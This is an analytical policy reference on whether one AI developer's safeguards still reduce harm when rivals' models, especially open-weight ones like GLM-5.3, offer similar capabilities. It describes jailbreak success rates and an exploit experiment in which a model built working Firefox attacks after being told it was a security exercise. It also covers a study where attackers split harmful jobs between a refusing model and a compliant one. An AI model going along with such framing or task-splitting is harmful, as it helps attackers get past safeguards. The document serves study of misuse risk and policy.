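There is much less public evidence on biology. UK AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its hacking tests. The nonprofit SaferAI tested models on cyber and biology tasks and found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the dual-use biology tasks, which could serve either medicine or weapons.

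CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions much more often and in more detail than American models with their public safeguards on, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI graded compliance and level of detail but did not check accuracy, so a detailed wrong answer would also have counted.

The gap in textbook knowledge has been small for some time. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored 83.8% on graduate-level science questions when CAISI tested it in November 2025, against 78.8% for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had put Opus 4 under ASL-3 only six months earlier. On CVE-Bench, a hacking test, K2 Thinking was well behind Opus 4, at 50.5% against 66.7%.

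This doesn't prove that K2 Thinking was as dangerous as Opus 4, because multiple-choice questions don't test the weeks of sustained help that most worried Anthropic. If biology follows the same pattern as hacking, open-weight models will be further behind on long projects than on single questions. Anthropic's classifiers also block dangerous biology, so a rival that trains on Claude's answers would miss much of it, as The Decoder suggested for hacking. A few months is a reasonable guess for the lag in knowledge, but there is little basis for estimating the lag in sustained help with a weapon.

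### A release that nobody can take back

Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model. Baptista and Chen reported that it also screened risky requests, monitored the model's work and trained it to refuse malicious tasks. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai then published the weights under the MIT license, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute them.

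None of these protections applies to someone who runs a private copy of the model, and they may not need to remove its trained refusals to misuse it. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques that failed against Claude. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but other testers also got past the safeguards with little trouble.

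The US government had Fable 5 withdrawn in June, but no government could do the same with GLM-5.3, because every downloaded copy still works and its owner can make more. Releasing a safer successor doesn't help either, because anyone who wants to hack can keep using GLM-5.3 instead of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is stronger overall but has reduced cyber ability.

### What a few months are worth

If open-weight models will reach the same level anyway, a closed developer's restrictions only create a delay, which defenders can use. The organizations that received Mythos Preview in April through Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. GLM-5.3's weights came out at the end of August, so these defenders had a head start of four to five months.

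A shorter lag gives defenders less time to fix flaws. Suppose, as an invented example, that defenders with access to the best closed model fix 20% of the remaining dangerous flaws each month. They would have 17% of the flaws left after 8 months, the middle of UK AISI's range for 2025, and 29% left after 5.5 months, the middle of its range for 2026. The shorter window is still useful, but attackers would have about 75% more flaws to exploit when it closed.

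Finding a flaw protects users only once they receive the fix, and publishing the fix can help attackers. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested this on Firefox, whose maker, Mozilla, publishes fixes to its code before users receive them. GLM-5.3 used the fixes to identify the flaws and build a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. The model compromised all six versions of Firefox released between September 17 and October 26, for about $1,000 each. Its fastest attempt took 12 hours.

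The experiment was harder to set up than those figures suggest. Ament and colleagues spent over $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, and the attacks on the most recent versions needed a second flaw that Mozilla didn't know about. They spent a similar amount on Chrome without producing a successful attack. They described the work to the model as a security exercise, and neither the model nor any company hosting it refused.

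Software makers have been advised to keep fixes private until they are ready to ship them, deliver them faster, and avoid publishing several fixes at once if an attacker could combine them. Firefox and Chrome now update every week, which may still be too slow when an exploit takes less than two days to develop. A head start of several months is therefore most useful to organizations that install updates promptly. It is probably less useful against biological weapons, since developing and stockpiling a vaccine takes much longer than updating a browser.

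### Closed rivals have no lag

A rival developer can offer an equally strong closed model straight away. GPT-5.5 came out in the same month as Mythos Preview, and in CAISI's tests it was worse at exploits but better at hacking puzzles. If OpenAI had given it weak safeguards, someone Anthropic blocked could have found comparable help that month, without waiting for an open-weight model to catch up.

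Closed models are also easy to use. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many for an ordinary computer, so most people would have to rent access from a hosting company. People need only an account to use a closed model. The Decoder cites a study showing that terrorist groups already jailbreak commercial chatbots to plan attacks.

How much this matters depends on the most lenient company at the frontier. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that five companies sell equally capable models, four of them stop 99% of dangerous requests, and the fifth stops 20%. A persistent misuser will end up using the fifth, so the average of 83% overstates the protection. CAISI's biology results suggest that no leading American company it tested was that lenient. Kimi K3 came closer to being such a model in July, when Moonshot still controlled all access to it and its safeguards did not stop the testers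 from carrying out attacks, but its hacking ability was well below the frontier.

A rival's closed model with lenient safeguards is a bigger problem than open-weight models while it is well ahead of them in capability, but the rival can fix this by tightening its safeguards. Once an open-weight model catches up, tightening the closed model's safeguards no longer keeps that capability from anyone willing to switch.

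## Does one developer's restriction still reduce harm?

A safeguard prevents harm only if the people it blocks give up or are less successful elsewhere. If most of them give up, the restriction still prevents a lot of harm, even though an alternative exists.

### The marginal-risk argument

At its strongest, the case for relaxing safeguards runs as follows:

1. A rival offers a model that is about as good at the dangerous task and has much weaker safeguards, and nothing this developer does will change that.
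2. Nearly everyone this developer blocks knows about the rival's model, can switch to it easily and will do so.
3. The rival's model helps them about as much, and having both models would help them no more than having one.
4. Keeping the safeguards therefore prevents almost no harm.
5. The safeguards burden legitimate users and take up effort that could prevent more harm in other ways.
6. The developer should therefore relax them.

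The idea of measuring risk this way comes from the debate over open-weight models. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) asked how much these models add to the risk of deliberate misuse, compared with closed models or older technology such as web search. For example, an open model might give accurate information about dangerous pathogens that was already on the internet. An earlier policy brief by some of the same researchers had recommended this comparison, according to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024).

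Kapoor and colleagues proposed six steps for studying any kind of misuse. The analyst identifies the threat, describes the existing risk and the existing defenses, gathers evidence of the risk that open models add, considers how easily society could defend itself against that added risk, and states what remains uncertain. Only one of the seven earlier studies they checked completed every step. When they applied the method themselves, they judged that open models added little risk in finding software vulnerabilities, at least in early 2024, but considerable risk in producing fake sexual images of real people.

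Closed developers now make the same comparison to decide whether they can weaken their existing safeguards, which changes who needs to produce evidence. In 2024, gaps in the research counted against people who wanted to restrict open models because of the harm they might do. A developer that removes a working safeguard is claiming that harm will barely increase, so gaps in the research should count against the developer. Kapoor and colleagues also cautioned that their framework can't settle release decisions by itself, since it doesn't weigh a release's benefits against its risks.

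The argument works only if the developer measures risk against other AI models rather than against the world before modern AI. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviews developers' safety policies and finds them inconsistent about which baseline they use.

### How much harm a restriction prevents

Suppose a developer's safeguards block a group of misusers. Let d be the share of them who move to a rival's model. Let r be their success rate there, divided by the success rate they would have had with the first developer's model if it had no safeguards. A fraction d × r of the harm then happens anyway, so the share that the restriction prevents is

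1 − d × r

In a hypothetical case where 70% of blocked misusers switch to another developer and are half as successful there, 35% of the harm still happens, so the restriction prevents 65%. In another where 90% switch and are 95% as successful, the restriction prevents only 14.5%. The table gives the share of harm prevented for other combinations.

| Share who switch (d) | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.75 | r = 0.95 |
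|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 92.5% | 85% | 77.5% | 71.5% |
| 70% | 82.5% | 65% | 47.5% | 33.5% |
| 90% | 77.5% | 55% | 32.5% | 14.5% |

The marginal-risk argument holds only if the share of people who switch and r are both high. If few people switch, a restriction prevents most of the harm even when the rival's model is almost as good. Public debate concentrates on how capable the alternatives are, which affects only r.

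These figures cover only people whom the safeguards block. If 20% of misusers find a jailbreak, a restriction that would otherwise have prevented 65% of the harm prevents 52%.

A restriction can also help the public a great deal while hurting the developer. In the earlier payoff tables, restricting alone no longer benefited the developer once 20% of blocked misuse moved to the rival. A developer in this position may have a commercial reason to drop its safeguards even though they still reduce harm.

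r depends on the task. Based on the exploit tests described earlier, r would be about 0.9 for someone who moved from Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3. It would be lower for long attacks on a network. Test scores are only a rough guide, since most misusers have less skill and patience than professional testers. d is even harder to estimate, because a developer usually can't see what a misuser does after leaving.

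### Do misusers know where to go?

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025), a policy brief from the research organization GovAI, examines when a developer could lower its safeguards to a rival's level without increasing misuse. Even under the brief's assumption that the two models are equally capable, the overall risk stays the same only if misusers know about the rival's model, can switch to it easily and gain nothing from using both.

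Misusers may not always know which models could help them. A developer may not publicize its model's dangerous abilities, and a would-be terrorist may turn to the best-known chatbot. Removing that chatbot's safeguards would then help that person, even though an equally dangerous model was already available.

They think switching is probably easy in most cases, but moving from a closed model to an open-weight one can take computing power and technical skill. Someone who has only used a chatbot on a website may not manage it, and resembles the novice whom Anthropic's biological safeguards are meant to stop. Renting access to an open-weight model from a hosting company makes the move easier.

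Some misusers are clearly familiar with several models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) gives several examples of groups that "hop between models". According to Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025), a group of Chinese-language accounts used ChatGPT to research automated phishing that they hoped to run on DeepSeek, and OpenAI and Anthropic each caught the same group misusing their models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese influence operator that used more than one model. It is reasonable to assume that d is high for experienced groups like these.

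Other people keep trying the restricted model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, some of which involved biological misuse. Less restricted models were available throughout. The people behind these operations may not have known about those models, may have thought Claude was better, or may have used several models at once. A developer's reports can't show which explanation is most common, or how many misusers never tried its model because they expected it to refuse.

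The formula leaves out a benefit seen in the reports: monitoring can help investigators even when blocking would only send the misuser elsewhere. Anthropic shared what it learned with authorities and other companies where appropriate. It could not have learned this from someone running a private copy of an open-weight model. A developer might sometimes learn more by watching an account for a while before banning the user.

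### Using two models together

Williams and colleagues think misusers probably gain something from having two risky models rather than one, since models have different strengths. They cite an experiment in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024).

In one part of the experiment, a simulated attacker wanted working programs that contained a deliberate security flaw. A strong model, Claude 3 Opus, refused such requests, while weaker open-weight models often complied but wrote poor code. The attacker gave the difficult, harmless part of the job to the strong model and the simple, harmful part to a weak one. Across 300 test cases, Opus and Llama 2 70B together succeeded 43% of the time. Opus never succeeded alone, and Llama alone succeeded in about 3% of cases at most, even when the job was split into the same two parts, so the gain came from combining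 the models and not just from dividing the work.

The size of the gain depended on the weak model. Mistral 7B succeeded 24% of the time by itself and 50% with Opus, while a larger model, Mixtral, improved only from 25% to 31%. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because GPT-4 judged all the results and Claude helped write the test cases, but the jump from 3% to 43% is too large for these factors to explain.

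The experiment supports both sides of the debate. Opus looked safe by itself, but adding it to a world that already had Llama made the attacker far more successful, which is a reason not to assess models one at a time. However, Opus's safeguards were on throughout, so a blocked misuser can apparently use a less restricted rival for the harmful steps and the restricted model for everything else. This raises r and makes the restriction less effective.

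Jones and colleagues did not test two unrestricted models together, which is the case that matters for a developer considering removing its safeguards. Two such models might well do more damage than one, especially if one is better at planning and the other at writing code. The amount of extra damage is unknown, and it would presumably be smaller if the rival's model were at least as good as the developer's at every step.

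### What research on crime shows

Criminologists have studied displacement for decades because people often object that better locks or more police just move crime elsewhere. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of projects that made particular crimes harder to commit. It found that displacement was the exception and, when it did occur, was usually smaller than the reduction in crime.

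The evaluations contained 572 checks for side effects, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement*. Displacement appeared in 26% of them. In 27%, evaluators found the opposite, a "diffusion of benefit", in which crime also fell in places or forms that the project hadn't targeted. Offenders switched to a different method of committing the same crime, the closest equivalent to switching AI models, in 22% of the 49 checks that looked for it.

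The 26% figure is how often evaluators found any displacement, not the share of offenders who moved, so it would be a mistake to use it as d in the formula. Evaluators may also have missed some displacement. *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* quotes an earlier warning that if displacement were complete, some of the crime would fall outside the areas and types being studied, or be too scattered to notice. This problem is worse for AI, because nobody can observe what people do with a downloaded model.

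The same research helps predict who will switch to another model. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing names three main influences on whether offenders switch: their motivation, their familiarity with the alternatives, and whether other opportunities are nearby. Casual offenders tend to stop, while career criminals look for another way. An open-weight model is always available to someone who knows how to use it. A curious teenager blocked by a classifier may not bother to look for another model, but a group that has already spent months on a weapon probably will.

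We may therefore learn little about the most dangerous misusers from the average one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90 of every 100 blocked people are casual, of whom 20% switch to a rival's model, and 10 are determined, of whom 95% switch. Overall, 27.5% switch. If the rival's model is 95% as useful, the formula implies that the restriction prevents 74% of the harm. But if the 10 determined people would have caused 90% of the harm, the people who switch account for 87.5% of it, and the restriction prevents only 17%. A developer could truthfully report that most of the people it blocked gave up, even though the restriction prevented little of the harm.

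#### When displacement was complete

The history of prescription opioids suggests caution about how much one developer's restriction would reduce harm. In 2010, a new version of the painkiller OxyContin was made harder to abuse. *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic* (Evans, Lieber and Power, 2019) found that opioid consumption stopped rising that August, that heroin deaths began to climb the next month, and that each opioid death the change prevented was replaced by a heroin death. *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) found that heroin deaths rose most in the states where people had misused OxyContin most.

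In the formula's terms, d × r was about 1. If heroin was more dangerous to the users who switched to it, r was above 1, and the whole benefit could have been cancelled out even if only some users switched. Addiction is an unusually strong motive, so the comparison fits determined attackers better than people merely tempted by an easy opportunity.

#### Websites that sell attacks

The closest online comparison may be "booters", websites that let unskilled customers pay a few dollars to knock a target offline with a flood of traffic. In December 2022, police seized 48 of the largest booters, about half of those then operating. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) tracked what happened after the seizures.

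Twenty-three of the 48 seized sites never returned. The other 25 came back under new web addresses, half of them within 19 hours, but attracted 80–90% fewer visits than before. About a quarter of the internet addresses that visited the seized sites had used more than one, which suggests that at least a quarter of customers already knew of several. The volume of attacks worldwide fell by 20–40%, though part of that may have been the usual dip around Christmas, and recovered within about six weeks. Police seized 11 booters the following May, nine of them for the second time. All 11 returned, and the seizures had little visible effect on the number of attacks.

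Many customers did not follow their old supplier, but the attacks came back anyway, probably because people found new services or methods. If AI misusers behave similarly, measuring a week after a developer tightens its safeguards would greatly overstate the lasting benefit. AI misusers might adapt even faster, because they can switch to a rival's model that is already running. On the other hand, many booter customers want to win a video game or get out of an exam, which takes one purchase, while a weapons project takes months of sustained help.

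Vu and colleagues also describe an earlier British campaign that worked for longer. Police spent a few thousand pounds on search ads warning people that these attacks are illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing for six months while attacks on other countries kept rising, though the effect ended soon after the ads did. The ads made people less willing to attack anyone, so those people had no reason to look for another supplier. For an AI developer, the equivalent would be to create a credible risk that a dangerous request leads to a police visit.

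### Harms that don't move to a rival

The formula applies to people who set out to do harm. Many people are harmed unintentionally, for example when a chatbot gives bad medical advice or makes someone's mental health crisis worse. These people aren't looking for the least restricted model, so a rival's carelessness doesn't cancel out a careful developer's safeguards.

Suppose two developers have 10 million users each, and a model seriously harms 1 user in 100,000 a year without safeguards and 1 in a million with them. If only the first developer has safeguards, its model harms 10 people a year and its rival's harms 100. If it drops them because its rival has none, the total rises from 110 to 200. Even if the safeguards drove 5% of its users to the rival, the total would be about 115, still far below 200. Accidents grow with the number of people exposed, as Williams and colleagues point out,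 so the marginal-risk argument gives a developer almost no reason to relax safeguards of this kind.

The argument is also weak for loss of control, in which an AI system escapes its developer's oversight and causes a catastrophe. If two models each have an independent 1% chance of doing this, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%. The second model almost doubles the risk, so its developer can't excuse releasing it by pointing to the first developer's recklessness. With ten such models, the chance is 9.6%. Williams and colleagues add that escaped systems might make each other more dangerous, for instance by exchanging code.

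When each developer poses a large risk, removing one reduces the total risk less. A reader's comment on the LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* imagines developers that each have an 80% chance of building an AI powerful enough to kill everyone, with a 10% chance that the first such AI is safe. The chance of disaster is 72% with one developer, 86.4% with two and 89.28% with three. The third developer adds less than 3 percentage points because the other two would probably have caused the disaster anyway. The post's author accepts this and adds that the risks are also linked, because if all the developers rely on the same flawed method, either every model is safe or none is, and one more developer changes little.

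The third developer's marginal risk is small only because the total risk is already very high. A rule that permits any small increase in risk would let that developer go ahead when stopping all three matters most.

### Judging a rival from the outside

A developer must establish three things before relying on the argument: that its rival's model has the dangerous ability, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own safeguards would add little risk. Williams and colleagues consider all of this very difficult.

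Developers struggle to judge even their own models, as Anthropic did when it couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed its threshold. To judge a rival's model, they may have to rely on press releases and scores from tests that aren't comparable. These sources can overstate the model's abilities, as Z.ai's claims about GLM-5.2's coding did. A rival's safeguards are even harder to judge, because companies keep some of them secret and others don't show in the model's answers. For example, a rival may block few requests but review conversations afterward and report the worst users.

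These mistakes mostly lead a developer to overestimate r, either because it overestimates its rival's abilities or because it underestimates the rival's safeguards. Suppose 90% of blocked misusers switch to the rival's model, and the developer believes they are 95% as successful there when the true figure is 50%. It will think its restriction prevents 14.5% of the harm, when it prevents 55%. The developer also saves money if it concludes that its own safeguards are pointless, which makes an honest error in that direction more likely.

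Open-weight models are much easier to judge than closed ones, because a developer can download one, run the same tests that it runs on its own model, and be sure that no hidden classifier is filtering the outputs. But open-weight models are harder for a novice to run. Developers therefore have better evidence of what a rival's open-weight model can do than of how many people would switch to it.

Outside testers can reduce the bias. Government institutes already compare models on the same tests, and companies have sometimes evaluated one another's models. A developer relying on the argument in good faith could ask an outside tester to estimate r, but would still have to guess d.

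### "Someone else will do it anyway"

Some people would think it wrong to sell a model that helps someone build a weapon, even if the developer could show that restricting the model makes almost no difference.

Philosophers have long disagreed about this excuse. Jonathan Glover's 1975 essay *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* describes a hundred armed bandits who each steal one villager's lunch. They feel guilty, so each bandit instead takes a single bean from every villager's plate. No bandit now makes a noticeable difference to anyone's meal, but the villagers are just as hungry. Glover uses the case to argue that harms too small to notice still count. The parallel for AI is many developers who each add a little to the total risk.

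Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), describes two people who shoot a third at the same moment, when either shot alone would have killed. Neither shooter made a difference to whether the victim died, but Parfit argues that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm, even if it does no harm by itself. Two developers with equally dangerous unrestricted models are in much the same position, and on Parfit's view they share responsibility for the resulting harm.

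Parfit's case fits best when both developers still have a choice. Once a rival has published a model's weights, a developer that restricts afterward can no longer help prevent the harm. It might still refuse to help attackers as a matter of conscience, which is a serious moral reason but not evidence that the restriction protects anyone. Someone who cares only about results will ask what else the developer could have done with the effort.

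*marginal risk is bs* compares AI developers to two laboratories that study dangerous viruses with poor security, each with a 1% chance a month of starting a pandemic. The second laboratory's carelessness doesn't excuse the first. Williams and colleagues make a similar point about aviation, where no company could persuade a regulator to relax its safety rules by pointing out that a competitor had killed more people. They acknowledge that people sometimes accept arguments from marginal risk in virus research, where one more laboratory working on a familiar virus may add relatively little risk, but note that such laboratories work under strict supervision.

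Leaks and plane crashes are accidents, and the risks from two careless operators add up. The comparison therefore works well for unintended harm and loss of control, but less well for deliberate misuse, where a determined person can try another supplier if one refuses.

The post's stronger objection is that the argument discourages cooperation. If each developer treats the others' behavior as fixed, all of them can end up unrestricted, as in the earlier payoff tables. A developer that relaxes its safeguards because its rival has none also gives that rival a better excuse not to adopt any. The argument therefore depends heavily on the claim that nothing a developer does will change its rival's behavior, which is the premise a developer has most reason to want to believe.

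### Several firms and one injury

Courts have faced a version of this excuse. They normally apply a "but-for" test, under which a company caused an injury only if the injury would not have happened without its conduct. When several companies each did enough to cause the injury alone, the test gives the strange result that none of them caused it.

Williams and colleagues give the example of a worker who spends time at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner can argue that the worker would have become ill anyway because of the other four. If courts accepted this, all five would escape responsibility for an illness they caused together. In some jurisdictions, courts set aside the but-for test in such cases and hold each company liable.

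Similar reasoning could apply to an AI developer if an attacker used several companies' models and each of them contributed to the harm. The developer could hardly claim that the harm was unforeseeable if it had recognized the danger, added safeguards and later removed them because a competitor had none. Williams and colleagues do not provide a full legal analysis, and the law differs between countries.

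The parallel is limited because every mine in the example exposed the worker to asbestos, whereas an attacker might use only the rival's model. In that case, the first developer contributed nothing to the injury, however weak its own safeguards were. Liability of this kind would therefore give a developer a reason to keep its safeguards, since some attackers will use its model even when they could have used another. The developer would be liable for its part in the harm, which the marginal-risk calculation does not count.

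### Effort that might do more good elsewhere

People who defend the argument can accept much of this and still ask why a developer should adopt safeguards that hardly make anyone safer. Researchers who maintain classifiers could instead find and fix software flaws or develop ways to detect outbreaks early, which would help defend against attackers whatever model they use. Broad safeguards also delay medical research, and the harm to patients who would have benefited matters as much as the harm to victims of an attack.

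The formula shows when this reply succeeds. Suppose that each year the misusers a developer blocks would cause $200 million of expected harm without safeguards, and that the safeguards cost the developer and its users $50 million. If the restriction prevents 65% of that harm, or $130 million, it is well worth its cost. If it prevents only 14.5%, or $29 million, it costs more than the harm it prevents, and the same money would do more good in any program that prevents more than $29 million of harm.

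For catastrophic risks, preventing even a small percentage of the expected harm can justify a large expense. If the expected harm were $2 billion, preventing 14.5% of it would be worth $290 million. The reply is therefore most convincing for harms that are limited in scale and easy to cause with other tools.

The argument is also more convincing for some safeguards than for others. Anthropic's original biology restrictions on Fable 5 took a valuable tool away from many scientists. A narrow classifier that adds about 1% to computing costs and rarely interrupts anyone needs to prevent very little harm to be worthwhile. A developer that finds its restrictions are doing little good could start by narrowing the most burdensome ones and keep the rest.

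The comparison with better uses of the money also depends on whether the developer would spend the money that way. A company that drops its safeguards can just as easily use the savings to train its next model or lower its prices.

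## Safety-policy clauses that depend on competitors

Several developers have written the marginal-risk argument into their safety frameworks through competitor clauses. These clauses make a developer's safeguards depend on what its rivals do, usually by letting the developer do less if its rivals do less. Such a clause can influence rivals even if the developer never uses it, because rivals can read in advance how the developer might respond.

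OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which the company last rewrote in April 2025, requires safeguards for any model that reaches a High or Critical capability threshold. High covers models that make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and Critical covers models that open up new ones. The framework explicitly allows OpenAI to reduce these safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection.

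Amazon needs no exception because its threshold already compares a model with what else is available. Under its 2025 framework, a model reaches the threshold for CBRN weapons only if it helps a non-expert materially more than other publicly available research and tools do. Under its own framework, Microsoft also considers what a model adds to existing tools, including open-weight models. Meta reserved its highest risk rating for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. Google DeepMind warned that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

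| Developer and date of policy | What triggers the clause | What it permits | What the developer must disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival has a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | Weaker safeguards against that type of risk | The change, and information showing that its safeguards are still stronger than the rival's |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Industry-wide risk is high, and Anthropic cites rivals' models to justify going ahead | Going ahead despite the high risk | How rivals compare, how that affected the decision, the benefits, and its efforts to get regulation |
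| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Other developers don't adopt similar protocols | Not adopting some of its own | Nothing specific to the clause |
| Meta, 2025 | The model isn't the only way to carry out the threat | A lower risk rating | Nothing specific to the clause |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Existing tools already give similar help | A lower risk rating | Nothing specific to the clause |
| Amazon, 2025 | Public research or tools already give similar help | Treating the model as below the threshold | Nothing specific to the clause |

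The last four rows describe policies that the companies published in 2025, so later revisions may have changed them.

A developer has to decide to use an exception, and OpenAI's rules require the company to tell the public when it does. When a threshold depends on how much a model adds to what people already have, a rival's release can lower the model's rating without any such decision.

Developers can avoid this problem by using a fixed baseline. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to comply with Californian and European law, measures how much a model helps with biological and chemical weapons compared with the tools available in 2021. For new kinds of weapon, Anthropic's current policy gives the example of a baseline world with only the best AI models of 2023. Even with a fixed baseline, a developer could use an exception to weaken the safeguards that go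 with a model's risk rating.

### OpenAI's four conditions

Before reducing a safeguard, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that a rival has a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must also judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

The requirement to stay more protective than a rival limits how far two developers can weaken their safeguards in response to each other. If OpenAI blocks 95% of dangerous requests and a rival blocks 60%, OpenAI could drop to 61%. The rival couldn't then use a similar clause to justify going lower, because it would have to remain stricter than OpenAI. But the least careful developer sets the limit. If that developer has released an open-weight model whose refusals anyone can remove, OpenAI would need only slightly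 more than no protection.

In that case, the condition on overall risk has to be the main limit on how far OpenAI can weaken its safeguards. Suppose half of the misusers OpenAI blocks move to the open-weight model and are 90% as successful there. By the formula in the previous section, 45% of the harm they would have caused still happens. At a 95% blocking rate, OpenAI's would-be misusers cause about 48% of the harm they would cause without any safeguards. If the blocking rate falls to 21%, they cause about 88%. OpenAI would still be much stricter than its rival, but the harm from this group would rise by 85%.

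OpenAI would make this estimate itself, and the framework gives no figure for a "meaningful" increase. OpenAI would also have little evidence about how many people switch (see the previous section). The public acknowledgment would let outsiders challenge the estimate, but OpenAI doesn't have to wait for their objections before making the change.

OpenAI began rewriting the framework in 2026. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, two developments had shown that the risks were growing: a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and preliminary evidence that an upcoming OpenAI model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for hacking.

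On September 1, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to meet the threshold. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI still made this decision under the existing framework. Later that month, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). OpenAI was working on a framework to codify the practice. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, sets out safeguards for research, internal use and public release. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a replacement for the April 2025 framework, so its competitor clause is probably still in force.

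The legal framework may limit how OpenAI can use that clause. It bars OpenAI from deploying a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels until OpenAI adds enough protection, and it makes no exception for when rivals are careless. California requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. A reduction that met all four conditions would therefore still have to keep the remaining risk acceptable, although OpenAI decides what level is acceptable.

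### gpt-oss and the existing open models

OpenAI had already used a comparison with rivals to support a release in August 2025, when it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. Because it couldn't control the models after release, it first retrained the larger one for biology and hacking, as an attacker might, to see how dangerous it could become. According to OpenAI, even the retrained version didn't reach the High threshold in either field. It also did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was itself below that threshold.

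This is an inability argument, and it would hold even if OpenAI had no rivals. But OpenAI also considered whether gpt-oss would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology, and concluded that it wouldn't, because existing open models came close to the retrained gpt-oss on most of the tests. The comparison probably overstated gpt-oss's advantage, since OpenAI had retrained its own model for the tests but not the others.

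OpenAI didn't need its competitor clause for this release, because a model below the High threshold doesn't require the safeguards that the clause would relax. The comparison with rivals only supported a decision that the inability argument already justified. If the retrained model had reached High, the comparison would have mattered far more, because OpenAI would have had to argue that releasing a dangerous model was acceptable when other models were nearly as dangerous.

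After the release of gpt-oss in August 2025, any developer that compared its model with existing open-weight models could include gpt-oss in the comparison.

### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's original promise was much stricter. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the 2023 policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk below acceptable levels. The 2023 text made an exception only for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, when Anthropic's own AI could help prevent it. An ordinary company with weak safeguards would not have justified the exception. Even in an emergency, Anthropic would loosen its restrictions only after consulting governments, and would explain its reasons publicly as far as it could.

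In October 2024 Anthropic added a footnote to its Responsible Scaling Policy that made its safeguards depend partly on what competitors did. If another frontier developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, reasoning that it would add little to the risk. If it did, it would also acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest heavily in persuading the US government to regulate. OpenAI adopted a similar clause six months later, but promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, which Anthropic's footnote did not require.

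Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect in February 2026, went further than the footnote's exception by dropping the unconditional promise. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends to the whole industry.

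This division remains in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July.

| What the AI can do | What Anthropic plans whatever rivals do | What it recommends to every frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 protections or better | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
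| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for more uses, and advice to policymakers | The same argument for well-funded groups, probably with much stronger security |
| Sabotage important work that people trust it with | Published assessments of its abilities, behavior and monitoring | A strong argument that it won't carry out sabotage that makes a catastrophe much more likely |
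| Automate or dramatically speed up AI research | Ambitious security research, records of all critical development work, alignment tests and better red-teaming | A strong argument that neither states, company insiders nor the AI itself will cause a catastrophe |

The two columns are nearly the same in the first row. Anthropic expects to keep meeting its own recommendation on known weapons, though it won't guarantee this against attackers who adapt. So under the current policy, the safeguards this reference has mostly discussed, such as the biology classifiers, don't depend on what competitors do.

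The columns differ most in the last row, where Anthropic thinks the danger could be greatest. It recommends controls that would restrain even a company's chief executive, and security against the strongest attackers who aren't part of a credible industry-wide safety regime. Acting alone, it promises research and monitoring but cannot guarantee that the resulting AI would be safe. Some of the more detailed plans are in a separate roadmap, whose goals Anthropic describes as public targets, not hard commitments.

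### What the current text says about rivals

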